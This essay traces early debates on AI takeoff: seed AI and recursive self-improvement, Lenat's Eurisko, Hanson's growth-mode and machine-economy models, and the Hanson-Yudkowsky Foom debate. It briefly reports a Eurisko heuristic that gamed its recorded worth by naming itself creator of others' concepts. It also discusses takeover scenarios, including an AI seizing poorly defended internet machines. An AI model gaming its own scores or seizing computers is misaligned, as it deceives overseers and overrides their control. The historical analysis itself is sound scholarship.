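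The "Transcend Point" is where each gain in intelligence raises efficiency enough to produce another gain at least as large, or at least large enough to keep the process going. Yudkowsky called the existence of this point the basic hypothesis of seed AI. Beyond it he placed a "Singularity Point", where increases in power, through better hardware, also raise the AI's intelligence. He left open whether growth after that would continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or stop at a level unimaginably far above human intelligence.

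An example shows why the threshold matters. Suppose the first improvement adds 0.1 to the natural logarithm of the AI's ability, a gain of about 10 percent, and each later improvement adds k times as much as the one before. The total added is 0.1 + 0.1k + 0.1k² + ..., which equals 0.1/(1 − k) if k is below 1.

| k | Ability after 10 rounds | Ability after 50 rounds | Final ability |
|---|---|---|---|
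| 0.5 | 1.2 times the start | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.9 | 1.9 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.99 | 2.6 times | 52 times | 22,000 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 148 times | No limit |
| 1.1 | 4.9 times | Over 10^50 times | No limit |

At k = 0.5, the AI's ability grows by about a fifth and then stops growing. At k = 0.9 it nearly triples, and at k = 0.99 it grows to 22,000 times its starting level. After ten rounds, however, an AI at k = 0.99 has made almost the same progress as one at k = 1, so anybody watching the early rounds would struggle to tell whether the improvement will eventually stop.

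The table also gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement comes in jumps. In *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), his reply to Hanson on 8 September, he predicted "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He argued that any slow improvement would come from human programmers or added computing power, because each gain either leads to enough further gains to keep the process going or doesn't. In the example, the AI becomes ten to a thousand times as able as it was at the start only if k is between about 0.957 and 0.986. Most lower values produce very little gain, and higher values produce an enormous one.

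But the example assumes that k stays constant, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose instead that the gains are 0.1, then a half of 0.1, a third, a quarter and so on. They add up to an infinite total, so the reaction never dies out, yet after a thousand rounds the AI has only about doubled its ability. Yudkowsky made the claim more general three weeks after the reply to Hanson, in *AI big wins* (Yudkowsky, 1998). Hanson had restated the loop as a set of equations in which each of three quantities changes at a rate that depends on the current levels of all three. Yudkowsky accepted the equations, apart from a quibble about notation, and said that any "reasonable" equation of the form y′ = f(y), where y′ is the rate at which y grows, gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp".

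That is too strong, because if f(y) is the square root of y, y grows with the square of time and neither levels off nor explodes. His preferred equation, y′ = e^y, reaches infinity in a finite time because he assumed that the growth rate rises exponentially with the level already reached. He called it "more realistic" than ordinary exponential growth but gave no measurements. Fifteen years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky named returns on cognitive reinvestment, represented here by k, as the key issue.

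### How long a round takes

The value of k does not determine how long a round takes. At k = 1, each round multiplies ability by about 1.1, so a tenfold gain takes 23 rounds. That is just over three weeks if a round takes a day, and 23 years if a round takes a year. Yudkowsky granted this in his September reply, saying that a seed AI might be slow enough for people to watch the snap in slow motion.

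A hard takeoff therefore also needs an argument about how the length of a round changes. Suppose the first round takes a month, k is 1, and every later round gets shorter in proportion to the AI's ability. Infinitely many rounds would then take ten and a half months, just as the infinitely many doublings of the speed explosion take four years. But if each improvement also takes 10 percent more work to find than the last, every round takes a month and the tenfold gain takes nearly two years.

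Yudkowsky's case for short rounds rested mostly on hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, which limits even the simplest human thought, while a chip of 2002 could carry out billions of sequential steps a second. Routine, uncreative thinking might therefore run orders of magnitude faster in an AI. He was less sure about an AI's full intelligence, which he thought might run substantially faster than a person's if it had enough hardware or had optimised itself enough. In the early rounds it might have neither, and a program that has to imitate the brain's massive parallelism uses up much of its speed doing so.

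### Why he expected it to pass human level

The argument so far does not establish where the jump would begin or end. More had suggested that it might end at about human level, and Yudkowsky put the case for this more forcefully. He noted that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which could be a coincidence but could also mark a universal bottleneck, and that someone guessing where AIs will stop "could do worse" than to guess the same place. Part of the support came from a principle he had proposed himself, Algernon's Law, which holds that any simple change that would make people much more intelligent must carry some evolutionary disadvantage, since otherwise evolution would already have made it.

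His answer was that human brains have never redesigned themselves. A genetically specified process wires people's neurons, and he compared it to a programmer with a much lower and quite different kind of intelligence. That programmer doesn't get smarter when the person does, so the fact that humans have levelled off isn't evidence about a mind that can redesign itself. This is a good reply to More, but it only removes a reason to expect a stall and doesn't show that such a mind will take off.

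By 2002 he had added an argument from coincidence. Humans were the first species to cross the threshold beyond which culture grows quickly, and they crossed it recently. Evolution had not reached a limit there. An AI could reach human level and stay there only if every route to improvement happened to be blocked at exactly that point. He concluded that AI could remain well below or well above human level for a long time, but not at human level.

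This argument works well against the idea that a law of nature stops AI at human level, but less well against limits that come from its builders. *Singularity Analysis* itself describes a seed AI that never becomes more efficient than the programmers who created it. Such an AI might stop near human level because it has learned everything its makers knew about making minds and can't yet discover more.

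His positive reasons for expecting a jump began with programming. Humans perceive shapes directly because they have a visual cortex, but they have nothing comparable for code. They write programs the way a blind painter would paint, one pixel at a time, and he thought this was why programs are so fragile. An AI could have a built-in sense for code, which he called a "codic cortex" and later a codic modality, and would see at once what code does and where it goes wrong. It might then beat human programmers long before it matched humans at anything else.

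He pointed out that compilers already do better than people on much low-level code. They aren't clever, and a person can still beat one on a short, important section, but they put far more effort into every line and never get bored. A more advanced AI might apply the same effort to the higher levels of its own design. The Foresight Institute's *singularity and the codic cortex* questioned whether such an AI would be immune to boredom. It argued that insects and present-day programs don't get bored but humans do, and that almost any architecture intelligent enough to count as a mind probably could. If so, an AI would lose some of the compiler's patience as it became intelligent enough to redesign itself.

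Yudkowsky also expected human-style thought and machine speed to strengthen each other. He imagined Kasparov with Deep Blue built into his mind. Kasparov would wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, pause for a fraction of a second while the machine examined a million moves, and have the answer. With closer integration, he would see each position together with the results of a million others, and skip straight to the dozen most plausible positions five moves ahead. Yudkowsky considered an AI with every human ability to be well past human level, because it would have this advantage in every field its algorithms could handle.

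He guessed that the last bottleneck would be understanding architecture. An AI would have to understand how its parts fit together before it could write new abilities or a better AI. Until then, it could only make its existing parts run better, and perhaps improve the routines that do this. He expected progress to stall just before the AI gained this understanding, somewhere below human level, and then to "go all the way". In his October message, he assumed 10^13 operations a second (a tenth of Moravec's estimate for the brain), code as efficient as human programmers could make it, and enough intelligence to design an architecture. From there, he expected the AI to stop only once it had become far more efficient than humans and could develop nanotechnology.

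Spare hardware could make the jump larger. Nobody knew how much computing power the first seed AI would need, but Yudkowsky thought a crude one might use a hundred times as much as a brain. If it then became as efficient as a brain, it could think as well as before on 1 percent of its computers and use the other 99 percent for more thinking. He wrote in 2002 that an impressive result could also attract enough funding to multiply an AI's computing power by hundreds. He compared this with human evolution, which took five million years to enlarge the prefrontal cortex sixfold, beyond what would be expected of a primate. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. He admitted that intelligence is more a matter of software than hardware, which limits the comparison.

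The same uncertainty about hardware led him to concede that an AI might stall at human level. If human programmers were more efficient than the process that wires the brain, they could build a seed AI with human-level ability on a tenth of a brain's computing power. It would have no spare hardware to expand into, and if it couldn't find efficiencies that its creators had missed, it would stay at that level, perhaps through two or three doublings of computing power. He thought it would eventually get past human level and guessed that this would take ten years at most. He gave no calculation for this, though computing power that doubles every 18 months grows about a hundredfold in ten years. He rated a long-lasting bottleneck somewhere on the way to superintelligence as "slightly plausible".

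### Which steps are deductions

Yudkowsky separated his reasoning from his guesses more openly than most people who later repeated the argument. He told Hanson that the argument was "far too rational to be certain". When asked what he was relying on, if not the history of other growing intelligences, he answered, in effect, that he had designed the program and this was how he thought it would work.

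Some of the argument follows from definitions. If every gain produces another at least as large, the gains don't run out, and if each is smaller than the last by a fixed proportion, they add up to a finite total. It also nearly follows that an AI as good as its programmers at everything they do could improve its own source code, since they did. Yudkowsky called denying this "the height of biological chauvinism". But such an AI would at first improve itself about as fast as its programmers could. Whether it then speeds up depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, which has to be learned from evidence.

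Evidence supports the claims about human brains and human evolution. People don't rewire their own neurons by design, and nothing in biology suggests that human intelligence is the highest possible. This evidence removes objections to a jump, but it doesn't measure k for any program.

The remaining steps are guesses, and he mostly called them that. They include the claims that a Transcend Point exists within reach of human programmers, that it lies below human level, that architecture is important, and that there is no later bottleneck. He said he attached "no great force" to the last claim. His strongest evidence for any of them was one program from the early 1980s. In 2002 he wrote that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast progress would be after that. The conclusion that machines would pass human intelligence in a sudden jump depends on all of these guesses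 and on the separate argument about time.

### Eurisko

Yampolskiy (2015) remarked in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that programmers have dreamed of software that improves itself since their field began. Around 2000, the example Yudkowsky cited most was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat had developed at Stanford from 1976. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), his plan for building a seed AI, he ranked Eurisko above every other AI program yet written, self-improving or not.

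Eurisko grew out of the failure of an earlier program. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, told the story from interviews with Lenat. For his doctorate, Lenat had written AM, the Automated Mathematician, and given it 115 basic concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for examples of a new concept, and another was to study the inverse of any interesting function. With these, AM worked its way from sets to numbers, addition and multiplication, then to divisors, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. After about 200 discoveries, it began to produce more poor concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good ones fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent.

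Lenat concluded that the heuristics had been written for sets and no longer suited the arithmetic AM was exploring. Writing a few new ones by hand helped slightly. He then thought of treating heuristics as another subject to explore, so that the program could use its rules of thumb to find better ones.

Lenat's first attempts failed. In *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper, he explained that AM had worked by making small changes to code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp is so closely tied to mathematics that a small change to the code for one useful mathematical concept often produced another. But small changes to a heuristic written in Lisp almost always made it useless or worse. So Lenat designed a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled "slots", such as its conditions, actions and worth. Changing one slot usually produced a heuristic that still made sense. Eurisko could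 now do to its heuristics what AM had done to numbers. It recorded how each heuristic performed and used those records to create more general or more specialised versions and to raise or lower each heuristic's worth.

Eurisko produced results in eight fields, including number theory, the design of three-dimensional chips, Lisp programming and the discovery of heuristics themselves. The best known came from Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. Lenat had never played it. He gave Eurisko 146 concepts from the rules, and over some weeks it simulated about 10,000 battles against itself, changing its fleets after each one. Most of the human players at the 1981 championship brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships with enormous guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small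 weapons. In its first battle it lost fifty ships and sank all but one of its opponent's, and it won the tournament easily. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before. Eurisko won again, because it had learned heuristics general enough to carry over, and the organisers asked Lenat not to come back.

This was a real case of a program using its own discoveries to make further ones, but Lenat was part of the process too. He read the output each morning, encouraged promising ideas and weeded out mistakes. He credited the win about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko, and thought neither could have won alone. That falls somewhere between the second and third of Yudkowsky's stages. Outside Traveller the gains were smaller. Eurisko invented a new kind of memory cell for computer chips, but Lenat noted that the most efficient way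 to build one was on the surface of a Möbius strip. It also rewrote some of its own Lisp code to run more efficiently.

Eurisko never came close to runaway self-improvement. After enough work on Traveller, it ran out of things to try, and over several days its list of Traveller tasks shrank until the program merged it back into the general list for games. One new heuristic seemed extremely valuable because its recorded worth kept rising, but Lenat found that it only looked for the most highly rated new concepts and entered its own name as their creator. He had also stored the program's main control loop in the same editable form as everything else so that Eurisko could improve it too, but every attempt introduced bugs. Lenat attributed this partly to the program's "inadequate mastery of programming".

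These failures fit Yudkowsky's account of the architectural bottleneck fairly well. Eurisko could improve its heuristics, and even its methods for improving them, but it couldn't write the machinery for a new domain or safely redesign its own. The project's biggest advance, the slot language, came from Lenat. The example can't show that an AI able to design architectures would have kept improving, because Eurisko never reached that point.

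Lenat, however, concluded from Eurisko that AI researchers had already found most of the big insights and that progress now depended on collecting very large numbers of small facts, which he set out to do in a project called Cyc. Hanson raised this on the Extropians list, asking how Yudkowsky could cite Eurisko as a big win and ignore what its author had learned from it. Yudkowsky answered, "Lenat's wrong." He said that Cyc had failed all its major goals, so Lenat had succeeded with one large insight and then failed with many small ones. Cyc's failure is evidence against Lenat's way of supplying the facts, but he could still be right that AI needed them, since a program that lacks common knowledge may run out of ideas however well it can rewrite itself.

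Other researchers couldn't test the two explanations by giving Eurisko more knowledge, or a better model of its own code, and running it again, because they didn't have the program. According to the LessWrong entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, the code stayed unreleased until Lenat's death in 2023. Yudkowsky thought later AI projects had hardly reused Eurisko's methods because the code was unreleased and the program was complex. He also acknowledged that its results were controversial and that Lenat might have mildly exaggerated them.

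## The view that growth would be gradual and widely shared

Most early sceptics of rapid takeoff accepted that people would build human-level AI but doubted that a sudden jump would follow. Several gave their reasons in the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised. He wanted everyone to test Vinge's version of the Singularity because people in earlier discussions had each defended their own versions.

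### The comments on Vinge

Vinge's audiences usually found human-level AI hard to accept, but not the step from there to superintelligence. By contrast, More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he questioned whether superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically, and whether everything would then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

On the first point, More granted that engineers could easily speed up a human-level AI, but he argued that a fast thinker still has to run experiments and wait for the results, and still has a human's limited imagination. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists haven't raised anyone to a higher level. A single AI might think much faster than one person, but a community of researchers can also save time by dividing up the work. He thought enormous improvements might take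 years, decades or even centuries without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, made a similar point about hardware. If programmers could model a small insect's intelligence in 1998, he argued, they would get only "a lot of very fast insects" from a million times more memory and speed.

Yudkowsky's reply about brains that cannot redesign themselves answers the part of More's objection about cognitive scientists. The part about dividing up work has a different weakness. In some research, each step depends on the one before, so a larger team can't start the tenth step until somebody has finished the ninth. A faster mind can shorten such a sequence, but it can't shorten the experiments, so this part of More's objection still holds.

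More's case against the second assumption was economic. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies to change the world, and that most of them would keep working at their usual pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", except in a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robotics when the superintelligence appeared. That is a large exception, since Bostrom thought, in his own comment, that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly by itself.

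Hanson argued against the idea that smarter minds produce still smarter minds ever faster, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, yet each further year of school eventually adds less to what they can produce. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating, and engineers had acquired far better computers without speeding up Moore's law, because their design problems had become harder too. He thought many people pictured a single engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 percent smarter, with each step as hard as the last. Under that assumption, its intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. Hanson also argued that if thinking becomes cheaper once, output jumps once and doesn't keep growing faster afterwards.

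All these examples involve human brains that stay much the same, so they can't settle what would happen if the brain itself changed. They do show that improvements can lead to further improvements for a long time without explosive growth, which the argument's supporters often overlooked.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, considered whether one group could get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. He noted that the United States had been unable to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons, and that trade, publication and imitation spread most technologies. Advanced projects also need specialists in many fields. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely lay somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. If that is right, a small team could not sustain development alone unless its AI could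 supply the missing specialists. He admitted that he had assumed little about ways of raising intelligence.

Bostrom was more interested in Vinge's opaque wall, the claim that nobody can know what comes after superintelligence. He doubted this claim, though he accepted that progress might become almost vertical and that superintelligence might arrive. He pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the outcome, nobody would have a reason to try to influence it. He expected a superintelligence to keep the values its creators gave it, barring a serious mistake, so a forecaster could start by asking who the creators would be and what they would want. Unlike the sceptics about speed, he thought the software might take only a few years given adequate hardware, and he suspected that the world afterwards might not contain several independent powers.

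Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, questioned whether superintelligent machines would take over. He suggested that they might not want to, or might prefer a niche that people don't occupy, much as humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth. He also thought people could rule out many futures by working out the limits that physics and mathematics place on any mind. For example, no machine, however intelligent, can copy an unknown quantum state.

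### Vinge's replies and Hanson's complaint

Vinge still leaned towards thinking that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. On that view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with far better intuition supplied by the unconscious part.

Vernor Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer. To support his expectation, he mostly repeated his analogy that faster machines would outpace human thought as human thought had outpaced natural selection. He also described how he might be wrong. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so exponentially better computers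 would bring only steady progress in what programs can do.

Vinge also said he would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers kept building large systems by conventional, deterministic engineering. If they turned to non-deterministic methods that resembled biology, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way. The neural networks behind present-day AI fit the second description fairly well, since engineers train them instead of writing out their rules.

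On 7 September 1998 Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines, and a world we can hardly imagine, might come within a billion years. Vinge was claiming that the machines would come within decades and transform the world within a few years after that, and Hanson objected that he had offered an analogy when the claim needed an analysis. As far as Hanson could tell, the analogy meant that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors that do the thinking. He countered that economic growth had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, even though brains ran at the same speed throughout. Since then, he added, growth had hardly accelerated even though computers had become vastly faster.

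Finney replied that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to affect the figures. Hanson answered that even if total computing power did set the pace of progress, and kept growing at its current rate, output would double perhaps every two years. He wasn't sure this was fast enough to count as Vinge's scenario.

Yudkowsky thought Vinge was right but agreed that nobody could debate the idea properly until someone turned it into a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge. By 16 September Hanson had given up, writing "O.K. Uncle" and concluding that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing but was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. The complaint was fair, because Vinge preferred to think in scenarios, which are useful for planning but give no reason to think that a one-month takeoff is likelier than a ten-year one.

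### Growth in steps

In June 1998, three months before the debate, Hanson (1998) told the list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that world economic history looked like a sequence of growth modes. The economy doubles at a steady rate within each mode, then switches to a much faster mode. He thought the next switch might come within about fifty years and bring a doubling time of between one month and four years.

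Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a series of exponential growth modes to estimates of world output over two million years, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. In the May 2000 revision, his preferred version had three economic modes, and he added the growth of animal brains for comparison.

| Mode | When it began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
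|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

Industry is dated so late because Hanson's formula allows a new mode to blend slowly with the old one. On this account, the world was still partway through the change in 2000, so output was doubling about every 15 years instead of every 6.3. If the next mode speeds up growth by as much as one of the earlier ones did, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks (6.3 years divided by each of the three ratios).

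This picture differs from accelerating change. The best-fitting curve of continuous acceleration reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10 percent on average, compared with 1.7 percent for the three modes. That comparison overstates the modes' advantage, because they have eight adjustable numbers and a simple accelerating curve has only a few. A later review, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, found it unclear how much weight any such trend deserves, and whether forecasters should extend the long acceleration or the slower growth of recent decades.

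The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks also suggests more precision than three ratios can support. One of the three compares two different things, brain size and economic output. Hanson had only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC. He also calculated that if the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

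Hanson still took the pattern seriously ten years later. His June 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, described what a switch as smooth as the Industrial Revolution would look like. Within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, the economy would be doubling every year. Within two more years it might grow a millionfold. This forecast is gradual only compared with Yudkowsky's. Hanson differed from Yudkowsky in expecting the growth to occur across the whole economy.

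### An economy of machine workers

The growth modes don't depend on AI, and the historical data don't show what might start the next one. Hanson looked for a cause by asking what the economy is always short of. In rich countries about two-thirds of income goes directly to wages, while any single industry accounts for a small share. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cheapen manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of the American economy, whereas a machine that could replace human workers would affect the whole economy.

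Ten days after the Vinge debate closed, Hanson announced a formal model of such an economy in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson) gives a fuller version. In the model, output depends on general technology, labour, computers and all other capital, such as factories and roads. At first machines only help people work. Once computing is cheap enough, they can also replace workers, and investors can produce as many machines as they want.

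For steady growth, the yearly rate is

(a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology, h is the growth of the human population, and c is the rate at which computing gets cheaper. The other letters measure how much output depends on human labour (α), other capital (β) and computers (γ). The bottom line reflects reinvestment. Part of each gain in output buys more capital and computers, which raise output again, so the more of production investors can expand in this way, the smaller the bottom line and the faster the growth.

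Hanson chose cautious values. He assumed that technology improves by 1 percent a year, the population grows by 1.5 percent a year, and computing halves in price every two years, which makes c about 0.35. He set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02.

- With human workers, growth is (0.01 + 0.004 + 0.007) / 0.48, or about 4.3 percent a year. The economy doubles every 16 years, roughly as it does now.
- With machine workers, labour's 0.25 moves over to computers. Growth becomes (0.01 + 0.094) / 0.23, or about 45 percent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

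The numerator rises about fivefold because the workforce now gets cheaper as fast as computers do, and the denominator halves because investors can now expand the workforce as well as the factories. The model does not require machines to be smarter than people. When Hanson made production depend 20 percent more on each input and adjusted the technology term to match present growth, the doubling time fell below six months. When he assumed that customers would insist on human service for some jobs, so that α dropped only to 0.05, the doubling time was 27 months.

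Once machines can do any job, wages fall as fast as the price of computers, possibly below what a human needs to live on. People could still become much richer if they owned a constant share of the machines and other capital.

More recent economic work supports the emphasis on workers over inventors. Trammell and Korinek found that automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not.

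But Hanson's model doesn't rule out runaway growth. When he tried a version in which technology improves as the economy gains experience in production, lowering α from 0.25 to 0.24 was enough to turn steady growth into acceleration without limit. He set this result aside to keep his estimates conservative.

The model also cannot rule out a single project taking control, because Hanson assumed competitive markets from the start. In the model, anyone can buy a machine worker at the going price, and investors shift their money until every kind of capital earns the same return. Hanson gave his reasons for expecting many owners elsewhere. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he argued that most innovations are small and come from the people who build and use things, so improving one part of a large system adds less and less to the whole. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he argued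 that innovators rarely hold long-term rights to their projects, so when a project promises unusually high returns, investors race to be first and their competition eliminates the excess return. Neither argument applies to a project that can improve in secret and needs nothing from outside, and ten years later the debate turned to such projects.

### UberTool and Engelbart

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's ability.

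Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose founders have found a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. They plan to spend millions repeatedly improving the whole set, keep the best results to themselves, and eventually enter the market with costs low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, as investors, that the plan had even a tiny chance.

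He noted that tools improve other tools all the time, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. He counted only three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky answered that the founders would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains or human brains. If they had one, he saw no reason its effects should be smaller.

Hanson's real-life example of the UberTool plan was Douglas Engelbart, and he thought no one had come closer to carrying it out. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and his team went on to make many of them. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. He understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for a team like his, and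 he had skilled people working on it for years.

Engelbart's plan didn't work. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson wrote that the tools hadn't made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. He doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. He asked why anyone should expect more from a small team of AI minds.

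Engelbart's team is only one case, and Engelbart never claimed that it could take over the world. The team's failure still shows that early insight and a deliberate plan to improve the means of improvement are not enough.

Hanson applied the same reasoning to minds. In a later post, "I Heart Cyc", he agreed with Lenat that the main thing AI programs lacked was knowledge. If ability is mostly a large stock of separate facts and skills, no single discovery can make an AI much more able in a week. A small project would also do better to buy or copy most of what it needs than to discover everything itself.

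The day after *Friendly Teams* appeared, Hanson published a list of factors that determine how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the rest. The gap widens when earlier wins make later ones easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when firms buy parts from one another, when information leaks, and when shared standards let one firm use what another has learned. Life on Earth was an extreme case of a wide gap, since one form seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals. The gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. Hanson attributed this mostly to information leaking more easily, which he thought was a good sign for the future.

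### Chimpanzees and insights

Yudkowsky accepted everything on Hanson's list but thought it left out the most important item, "recursivity", by which he meant how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or structure. He believed this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't.

The human brain is built from much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is only three or four times as large, but chimpanzees have built nothing close to a civilisation. Yudkowsky concluded that a modest change in the design of a mind can make an enormous difference to what it can do. The gains also stayed with humans, because they didn't sell their improvements to chimpanzees and chimpanzees couldn't copy them.

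Hanson had explained the same history differently in 1998. He thought the decisive step was language, which let people share inventions and pass them on, so that tools and farming could spread. On this account, human success is an example of widely shared growth, and the group that pulled ahead was a species of millions with no leader. Yudkowsky's explanation implies that people could share inventions only because their brains had already changed, and that a further change might have effects just as large. The two explanations are compatible, and the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed. It does show that trade and copying can fail completely when one side can't use what the other knows.

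Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that progress consists mostly of small, separate pieces. Some discoveries make others possible, and a few insights make a whole class of problems easier. Someone who has learned calculus, for example, can use routine methods to solve thousands of problems that would otherwise each need a clever trick. An AI that found insights of this kind about its own thinking might gain a great deal of ability at once. Hanson could reply that such insights are rare, and that even calculus took generations of further work before engineers could use it to design bridges and engines.

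Yudkowsky's answer about Engelbart depends on the difference between a tool and a mind. A mouse or a better screen speeds up part of an engineer's work but doesn't change the engineer's brain, which does most of the inventing. If tools can speed up only a fifth of the work, even perfect tools raise output by just a quarter. An AI that redesigns itself, like Yudkowsky's seed AI, changes the part that does the inventing. Hanson wasn't persuaded. He wrote that he wasn't sure he understood "recursivity" and didn't see why past gains should help an AI more than they help a human team with its tools.

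Yudkowsky pointed out that although rivals can copy a design, they can't both use the same computer. An AI that took over the poorly defended machines on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. He added that Engelbart was willing to share the mouse with fellow scientists, whereas AI projects with different values would have less reason to cooperate. Hanson could point to shared standards in response. If many projects build their AIs from common parts, a discovery made in one is easy to use in the others.

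They also disagreed about what counted as evidence. Hanson trusted concepts that economists had already tested on many ordinary cases, and he wanted Yudkowsky to test terms such as "recursion" in the same way before applying them to something unprecedented. Yudkowsky replied that economists had tested their concepts in a world where the brains doing the research never changed. He preferred to reason from causes, even if he could then predict only the direction of change and not its timing. Each had a point, because growth economics might well fail for minds that redesign themselves, and a theory built for that one case has no past successes to support it.

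Two questions of fact remained. The first was whether improvement sustains itself, with each gain in an AI's ability making the next easy enough to keep the process going. The second was whether the gains stay inside the project that made them or spread through trade and copying before that project gets far ahead. If improvement sustains itself but spreads, the result looks like Hanson's economy, which doubles within months and has many owners. If the gains stay in one project but soon run out, the project ends up like Engelbart's. Yudkowsky's takeoff requires improvement that sustains itself and stays in one project long enough for that project to overtake the rest of the world.

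## The case for building it as soon as possible

Vinge hoped that takeoff would be slow. The Singularitarians mainly wanted it to begin as soon as possible. Yudkowsky made most of the case for this between 1998 and 2000, in essays and in messages to the Extropians list. It runs roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence could solve the problems that people now tackle one at a time, such as disease, poverty and war.
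2. About 150,000 people die every day, so a great many lives depend on when it arrives.
3. Programmers only have to get a self-improving program started, so a few people could bring that date forward.
4. Competition will lead someone to build a superintelligence anyway, so holding back prevents nothing.
5. If it comes too late, people may already have destroyed themselves with molecular nanotechnology.

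Anyone who accepted all of this had a strong reason to give up other good causes and work on AI.

### One project in place of many

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) listed child abuse, illiteracy, old age, poverty and tyranny among the evils he was working to stop: "All of it. Permanently." Worley wrote in *Singularitarian FAQ* that Singularitarians worked only on technologies that led to the Singularity, because everything else would afterwards either stop mattering or develop much faster.

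This reasoning is powerful if its assumptions hold. Suppose a doctor who saves 100 lives a year leaves medicine to work on AI for ten years, so that 1,000 people die who would have been saved. With 150,000 deaths a day, the move saves more lives than it loses if it brings the end of death forward by ten minutes. The same is true, on average, if it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing that date forward by a week. By this reasoning, the fact that the project would probably fail was a weak objection to it.

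But small risks of harm count just as heavily in this calculation. The world had about six billion people in 2000. If the doctor's work raised the chance of an AI killing everyone by one in six million, that would cancel the whole gain. Nobody could estimate either effect nearly that precisely, so the calculation can't show whether a given contribution does more good than harm.

The reasoning also assumes that the world's problems remain unsolved for lack of intelligence. Measles still killed hundreds of thousands of children in 2000, decades after researchers had developed a cheap vaccine. To end deaths like these, a superintelligence would have to change what people do, or act without them. An AI project would also save nobody until it succeeded, while vaccination was already saving children.

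### What a year of delay costs

At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay. Yudkowsky often used the daily figure, and wrote in the *Principles* that all four of his grandparents were alive and he wanted them to stay that way. But preventing these deaths wasn't his main reason for hurrying. In December 1998, Bostrom told him on the Extropians list that he thought it would be right to postpone the Singularity by a year if doing so would dramatically raise everyone's chances of surviving it.

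Yudkowsky largely agreed about the principle. He replied that he didn't morally care when the Singularity happened, as long as it came within the next thousand years or so, and that he suspected urgency was "a human perversion". He would choose a more probable Singularity over an earlier one. He was in a hurry because he thought that the longer it took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first.

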